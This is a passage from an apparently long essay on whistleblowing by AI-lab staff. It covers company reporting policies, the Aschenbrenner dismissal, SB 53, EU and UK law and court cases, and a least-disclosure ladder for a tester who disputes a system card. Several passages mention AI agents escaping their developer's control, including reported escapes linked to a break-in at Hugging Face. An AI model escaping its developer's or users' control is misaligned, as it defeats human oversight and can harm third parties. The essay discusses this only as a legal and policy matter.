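4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

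Under the fourth principle, staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, and remain free to go to the public until then. The signatories were offering to delay going public, but the company would not get to see every concern privately first, because the process they wanted would also send concerns to regulators and an independent organization, as well as to the board.

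William Saunders, one of the signatories, explains the difference between the third and fourth principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details that would help a competitor copy a system, while confidential information is anything not public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The tester's three scores would be confidential but hardly a trade secret.

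Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error. In remarks quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he argued that it would leave safety staff free to disclose whatever they personally saw fit. He also warned that leaking secrets would destroy the trust that had let staff talk openly about AI risk. His argument overlooks the letter's condition that other processes must have failed first. But the letter does not define failure or specify how serious a risk must be, so someone who had lost a minor argument could claim its protection. Defining when those processes have failed and setting a minimum standard of evidence would answer much of his objection.

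OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI says it opened the hotline that April. Neither gave staff an anonymous way to reach an independent organization.

### What companies publish about their channels

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Staff may raise a safety concern with their team, the compliance department or an anonymous "Integrity Line". They may also report to an outside authority without telling the company first, so OpenAI itself does not require them to exhaust its channels before going to a regulator. The policy gives no similar general permission to go to the press.

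OpenAI's new policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns and does not formally investigate them. Compliance staff and experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. A false system card might count as misconduct if someone intentionally broke a safety policy. If the tester's company had the same rules, the tester should report the card as possible misconduct and the model as a safety concern. The 30-day update could still arrive 16 days after the release.

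AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. But it found no appeal process, no direct route to the safety committee, and no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may have some of these without describing them, but staff cannot rely on procedures they don't know about.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its safety framework. Anonymous reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy and to have outsiders review it, which AIWI says no other frontier developer had done. The policy would cover a false claim that a model was below a danger threshold, but it might not cover a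 danger the framework permits.

Google DeepMind had not published its own whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Meta had not published a complete policy either. xAI said it had one but kept it private (Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). European rules may eventually make some of these details public, since the EU requires organizations with at least 50 staff to set up internal channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

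The table combines average scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) with the grades its reviewers gave in July 2026. The scores predate Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's new one. The grades also cover each company's structure and record.

| Company | What it had published by January 2026 | Policy score out of 10, late 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
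|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | 4.8 | C |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | 4.9 | C− |
| Meta | No complete policy | 2.2 | D+ |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | F |

Google DeepMind scored highest without publishing a policy, partly because Google described its private rules in a survey. Staff can benefit from good private rules, but outsiders cannot check them.

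A company's behavior can also undermine a good policy. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it. Each breach could cost her $50,000. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take the case as a warning, even though her book was not a report about AI safety.

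The Future of Life Institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid. Companies could help settle this by publishing how many reports they receive, what they do about them, and how many of the people who made them are still employed a year later. AIWI found that no major AI company published such figures.

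### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner took a security concern to OpenAI's board, and he believes he lost his job because of it. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By his account, as thezvi summarizes it, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against spies, particularly from China. He sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident. Human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

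OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the main official reason was that he had shared the planning document with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing anything confidential. When he asked what was secret in it, the company pointed to a line about preparing for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he says the team had already discussed publicly. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document. He says someone told him he was being fired rather than just warned because of the security memo. He refused to sign the exit papers and gave up equity worth nearly $1 million.

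An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns but that they had not led to his departure. She disagreed with his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. She did not address the formal warning in her published remarks.

On either account, Aschenbrenner did what De George's rule requires by taking his concern to the board. He did not need to show that the board already knew about the incident, because his memo was about weaknesses that might allow another. It is less clear that he would have been justified in taking the memo outside. Describing the weaknesses publicly could have helped the spies he was worried about, and he would first have needed to give the board time to respond.

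If his account is accurate, his colleagues had strong evidence for the retaliation exception, at least for concerns about security. If OpenAI's is accurate, they learned little from the dismissal about what happens to people who write to the board. The two accounts conflict on why the company fired him, and as with the October 2026 dismissals, outsiders have not seen the records that could settle it. It would help to know whether OpenAI had punished anyone else for sharing similar documents, and whether the people who decided to fire him had also objected to the memo.

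OpenAI's current policy defines retaliation to include any adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. A formal warning for writing to the board about security would be hard to reconcile with that policy. An employee who received one today could complain to the company or go straight to an outside authority. But the policy describes no internal way to appeal if the company rejects the complaint.

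## Whom to tell and how much to disclose

A researcher who takes a concern to an outside authority should follow the principle of least disclosure. Among the recipients who can deal with the danger, the researcher should choose the one in whose hands the information would do the least harm, and pass on only what that recipient needs. The court in *Tarasoff* asked something similar of therapists, who may have to warn a victim but should reveal no more about the patient than the warning requires.

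"Least" here means the least that will work. A regulator who hears only that a company is careless about biological testing has nothing to check, and the researcher may lose their job over a warning that changed nothing. In the threshold calculation, disclosing less reduces the damage if the researcher is wrong, but disclosing too little also reduces the chance of preventing harm.

A researcher can often disclose less than they have. An official with the power to demand records needs to know which ones to demand, but does not need copies from the researcher. SB 53 helps preserve such records by requiring a developer that blacks out part of a safety document published under the law to keep the full text for five years, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The researcher can also disclose in stages, starting with the kind of problem and the release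 date, and sending results only once the recipient has a secure way to receive them. A researcher who tells a regulator first can still go to a reporter later, but cannot undo a disclosure to the press.

### Comparing the recipients

| Recipient | Power to act | Ability to judge the evidence | Secrecy | Legal protection for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own lawyer | None over the company | Good on the law, usually poor on the science | Very high | Strong |
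| Regulator or attorney general | Can investigate and sue over breaches of law | Often limited for AI | High, though officials may share a report | Usually the strongest |
| Government AI institute | Can test and advise | High | High | Depends on the country and the institute |
| Legislator | Can hold hearings and change the law | Limited without expert help | Varies | Good in some places, doubtful in others |
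| External evaluator | Can press the company or publish | High | Depends on its agreements | Weak, unless the company has authorized the contact |
| Journalist | Can create public pressure | Varies | Can hide the source, but intends to publish | Weak in the US, conditional in Europe |
| The public | Can create pressure | Includes both experts and attackers | None | Weakest |

The researcher's own lawyer is usually the best person to tell first, because the lawyer must keep the conversation confidential and can work out who else the researcher could tell with legal protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, suggests consulting a lawyer before using even an internal channel and notes that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. The company's lawyers can't fill this role because they represent the company.

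A researcher should not automatically disclose everything, even to a lawyer. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher worried about something dangerous but legal may not have that immunity. They can first describe the problem without the secret details and ask whether the lawyer needs them.

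The bodies with the most power over a company are often not the ones that best understand its tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. A government AI institute would understand ten biological test runs much better than a prosecutor, but it cannot stop a release. A researcher can partly solve this by telling the attorney general which institute could check the results.

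### California

California Labor Code section 1102.5 (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024) protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of law. They may tell a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it, and they may testify before a public body holding an inquiry. They need only reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, which could cover a tester who would not approve a false system card.

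SB 53 made this older law much more useful to AI staff by placing new duties on developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee in any job can therefore report a breach of these duties under section 1102.5.

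The law also added section 1107.1, which lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. As FindLaw sets out its terms, protection requires the following:

1. The person is a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. They have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".
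3. That danger results from a catastrophic risk.
4. They tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The third condition is hard to meet. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes a model that taught terrorists to make ordinary bombs, however many people it endangered, and one that harmed hundreds of people in separate incidents.

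The statute sets no minimum probability, so a researcher does not have to show that a disaster is more likely than not. But if an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' escapes in early July 2026, they might have struggled to show that the potential harm was large enough. Although the break-in at Hugging Face was serious, it would have been hard to foresee 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage beforehand. If the company had lied about the escapes, the employee could have reported the lie without predicting harm on that scale.

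A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract, policy or rule that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses.

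A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. This would help an employee considerably in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company has given outsiders few details. But METR, a private nonprofit, is not on the list of protected recipients, so the law would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with it.

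Other gaps concern who is protected and whom they can tell. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect contractors or the staff of external evaluators, though a court might treat a long-term contractor as an employee. It is also unclear which employees are "covered". The term might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks, or everybody who works on information security. "Federal authority" might not include a member of Congress, and neither section expressly protects disclosures to the press.

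Disclosing as little as possible also has a legal advantage. Section 1102.5 does not restrict what employers do to employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a tester who reports three scores faces much less risk from that exception than one who attaches the company's training methods. Reports by covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks. The law does not guarantee that the employee's name will stay secret.

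### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Under Better Regulation's *Article 6 Conditions for protection of reporting persons* (2019), they must have reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that the information is true and that the directive covers it. They may go directly to an outside authority. During the negotiations, the Council of the European Union said that countries should encourage people to report internally first but let them choose the channel that suits the case.

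Going public is a further step with its own conditions. Article 15, in *Chapter IV Public Disclosures*, protects someone who has already reported to an outside authority, with or without an internal report, and has seen no appropriate action within the time allowed. That is normally three months, or up to six for some outside reports. A person may also go public immediately with reasonable grounds to believe any of the following:

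- The breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- Reporting to an authority would risk retaliation.
- An authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

The AI Act extended the directive to violations of the Act's own rules from August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, accepts reports through an online tool. The directive also covers many contractors, former staff and people who help a whistleblower, so an evaluator's employee would have a better claim to protection than in California. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if it is necessary to expose a breach and the person meets the directive's other conditions.

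The directive requires a breach of law. Releasing a model with a grave danger that nobody has tried to reduce could be one, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Even where no law has been broken, companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from work done for the company, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, according to Kodama and Chen.

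A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but should not assume that the directive protects them. Kodama and Chen say it protects people whose contracts are governed by EU law. California's section 1102.5 covers violations of state, federal and local rules, so it is doubtful that it would help someone punished for reporting a breach of EU law.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem. These include a crime, a failure to meet a legal obligation, the deliberate concealment of either, and a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or threaten a minimum number of people.

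The Act sets stricter conditions as the audience widens:

1. A worker can tell a lawyer while seeking legal advice, without meeting any further condition.
2. A worker can tell the employer on the basis of the reasonable beliefs described above.
3. To tell a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons", the worker must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its responsibilities and that the information is substantially true. The list includes members of the House of Commons.
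4. To tell anyone else, including a journalist, the worker must in addition not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must also have raised the matter already with the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation, or reasonably fear that the employer will destroy evidence when there is no prescribed person to tell.

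If the problem is "exceptionally serious", the worker can skip the preconditions at the end of the fourth step. Tribunals still ask whether the disclosure was reasonable and pay particular attention to who received it. Sending a biological-weapons result to a specialist would be much easier to defend than posting it online. The Act voids any agreement that tries to prevent a protected disclosure.

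The danger must exist already or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, an appeal tribunal read "likely" in the Act's provision on legal obligations to mean more probable than not. A tester who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous might not meet that standard. The tester could argue that releasing a model after an unexplained alarming result itself endangers people, as selling a car with untested brakes would, but a tribunal might not agree.

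### Guja and Halet

The European Court of Human Rights has built a similar ladder out of freedom of expression. Iacob Guja was head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office when he gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering in criminal cases. The office dismissed him. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled that this had violated his rights, after considering six questions:

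1. Did he have another effective channel for the disclosure?
2. How strong was the public interest in the information?
3. Was the information authentic?
4. How much damage did the disclosure do to the employer?
5. Did he act in good faith?
6. How severe was the punishment?

The court held that people should normally go first to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only as a last resort, when telling either of those is clearly impracticable. Guja had no effective alternative to going public. After he won, the office took him back but soon dismissed him again, and in 2018 the court found a second violation.

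*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) refined these criteria in a case about conduct that was mostly legal. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, holding that the documents revealed too little new information to justify the harm to the firm. The Grand Chamber of the human rights court disagreed by 12 votes to 5.

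The court recognized three kinds of information that a whistleblower may serve the public interest by revealing: illegal acts, acts that are legal but reprehensible, and matters that provoke a debate about whether the public is being harmed. The public interest is generally strongest for the first kind and weakest for the third. The court also widened the fourth question, so judges must now consider the damage to everyone affected, including PwC's clients and the public, and not just to the employer. Someone who has checked the information carefully does not lose protection merely because it turns out to be wrong.

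These changes could both help and hurt an AI researcher in Europe. A company's lawful decision to release a dangerous model could well count as reprehensible, and a dispute over how much risk to accept could at least belong to the third kind. But judges who count all the damage would include what an attacker could learn from a leaked transcript. The Convention binds the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including the UK, so a researcher employed in the US cannot rely on it against an American company.

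### The proposed federal law

The US has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to a range of recipients, including regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority to act, but not the press. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back with twice the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

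Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee. Neither the original bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

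Much of the disagreement over whistleblower laws is about whether they should cover reports of dangers that break no law. Supporters of protecting these reports argue that the gravest risks from AI are often legal. Sayidali and colleagues add that the law protecting federal employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that Illinois uses it for private companies too.

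One argument against protecting people who report dangers that break no law is that almost any disagreement about AI policy can be described as a danger. A company could find it hard to discipline someone who disclosed secrets because they thought it was moving too fast. The Institute for Law & AI favors this protection but accepts that a law covering every disclosure would let rivals obtain secrets by hiring away employees, and might help attackers or foreign powers copy dangerous abilities.

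Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that her force was too small to keep people safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how bad it would be. Under that test, a warning that AI may one day escape control would be much weaker than one based on ten test runs of a model due for release in two weeks. Chambers got her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

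Limiting who may receive a report addresses much of the worry about secrets. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI, which would reassure companies about their trade secrets and make action on a report more likely. They warn against protecting reports of a danger only when the company has broken its own policy, because that would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 has a milder version of this problem. It makes large developers' safety frameworks binding, so a vague framework gives staff less to report. The best of these options seems to be a law that protects people who confidentially tell competent officials about a danger, even if the company has broken no law, but doesn't extend the same protection to publication.

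### Where law and morality differ

A disclosure can be justified even if the law doesn't protect the person who makes it. An employee would have been justified in phoning Hugging Face during the break-in, or in warning the German wiki's moderators, but California's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include the victims of an incident. A researcher may also have good reason to report a danger that threatens 40 people, or to report a danger while working for an evaluator, and still have no claim under SB 53.

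A disclosure can be lawful and still be unjustified. Suppose a company mistakenly sent a required safety summary to the state a day late. An employee who reported this to the attorney general to embarrass a rival at work would probably be protected, but the report would do little except waste an official's time. A researcher might also send an agency a full transcript with instructions for making a virus more dangerous when the scores would have been enough. Neither the promise to the employer nor the duty to protect the public would justify that, even if the agency could lawfully receive the transcript.

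These differences are partly deliberate. Whistleblower laws mainly restrict what an employer may do to someone who speaks up, and a court needs conditions it can check years later, such as who received the report and whether the belief was reasonable. Motive is hard to prove, and examining it lets companies shift the focus of the case to the whistleblower. The UK dropped good faith as a condition of protection in 2013, although a tribunal can still reduce compensation by up to a quarter if the report was not made in good faith. A person deciding what to do cannot set aside motives, side effects and better alternatives as easily as a court can.

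The law still matters morally, because protection lowers what a researcher stands to lose and leaves less excuse for silence. When a statute forbids contracts that block a certain report, the company has little basis to complain that the report broke a promise. But protection often arrives late, as Chambers and Guja found. California's penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is trivial for a large developer. An employee can also sue for damages.

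### The ladder in the hypothetical case

Suppose the tester works in California for a large developer, and the head of research has refused to order new runs without addressing the evidence. The tester very probably counts as a covered employee, because the job is to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the tester has decided to go outside, least disclosure suggests the following order:

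1. Tell an independent lawyer what the draft card claims, what the runs showed and when the model comes out. Leave the model's answers on the company's systems.
2. Send the attorney general a short report, through the lawyer or the state hotline. It should state that three of ten runs crossed the threshold, that the draft card puts the model below it, and that the manager thinks the runs were faulty. It should also identify the records to request and the release date.
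3. Suggest that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine the runs, or contact it directly if the lawyer thinks it counts as a federal authority. Its experts might need the test set-up as well as the scores. They should see the model's answers only if they ask for them and provide a secure way to send them.
4. Tell a legislator, if at all, that a dispute over a safety test is unresolved and which agency has the report. A legislator can ask the agency what it is doing without knowing the results.
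5. Give a journalist or the public no more than is needed to create pressure. The model's answers should never be part of it.

The tester should lead with the system card. If the card is false, publishing it would probably violate SB 53, and the tester can report this without forecasting how many people might die. The company might escape liability by showing that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but the tester needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. Because the card is still a draft, the lawyer should check whether the law covers a violation that has not happened yet. The danger itself is a second ground for the report, and a biological weapon is one of the few threats SB 53 names.

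If the card is accurate and the release is the only danger, just the second ground applies. The tester could still go to the attorney general, but the colleague who works on voice features probably would not have the same protection. That colleague would do better to pass the concern to someone on the safety team.

The choice of recipient can determine whether disclosure does more good than harm. With the earlier figures, sending a regulator the scores with the doubts attached does about 8.4 units of good on average instead of 2.8, because attaching the doubts reduces the damage from a false alarm from 10 units to 2. Suppose giving the same scores to a newspaper raised the chance of preventing the harm from 5 percent to 8, but also raised the damage from a false alarm to 30 and the cost of disclosing to 10. It would then do about 7 units more harm than good on average. The newspaper would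 be the better choice only if publicity had more than about a 13 percent chance of preventing the harm. If the regulator could do nothing, publicity would still need more than about a 10.5 percent chance to be better than silence.
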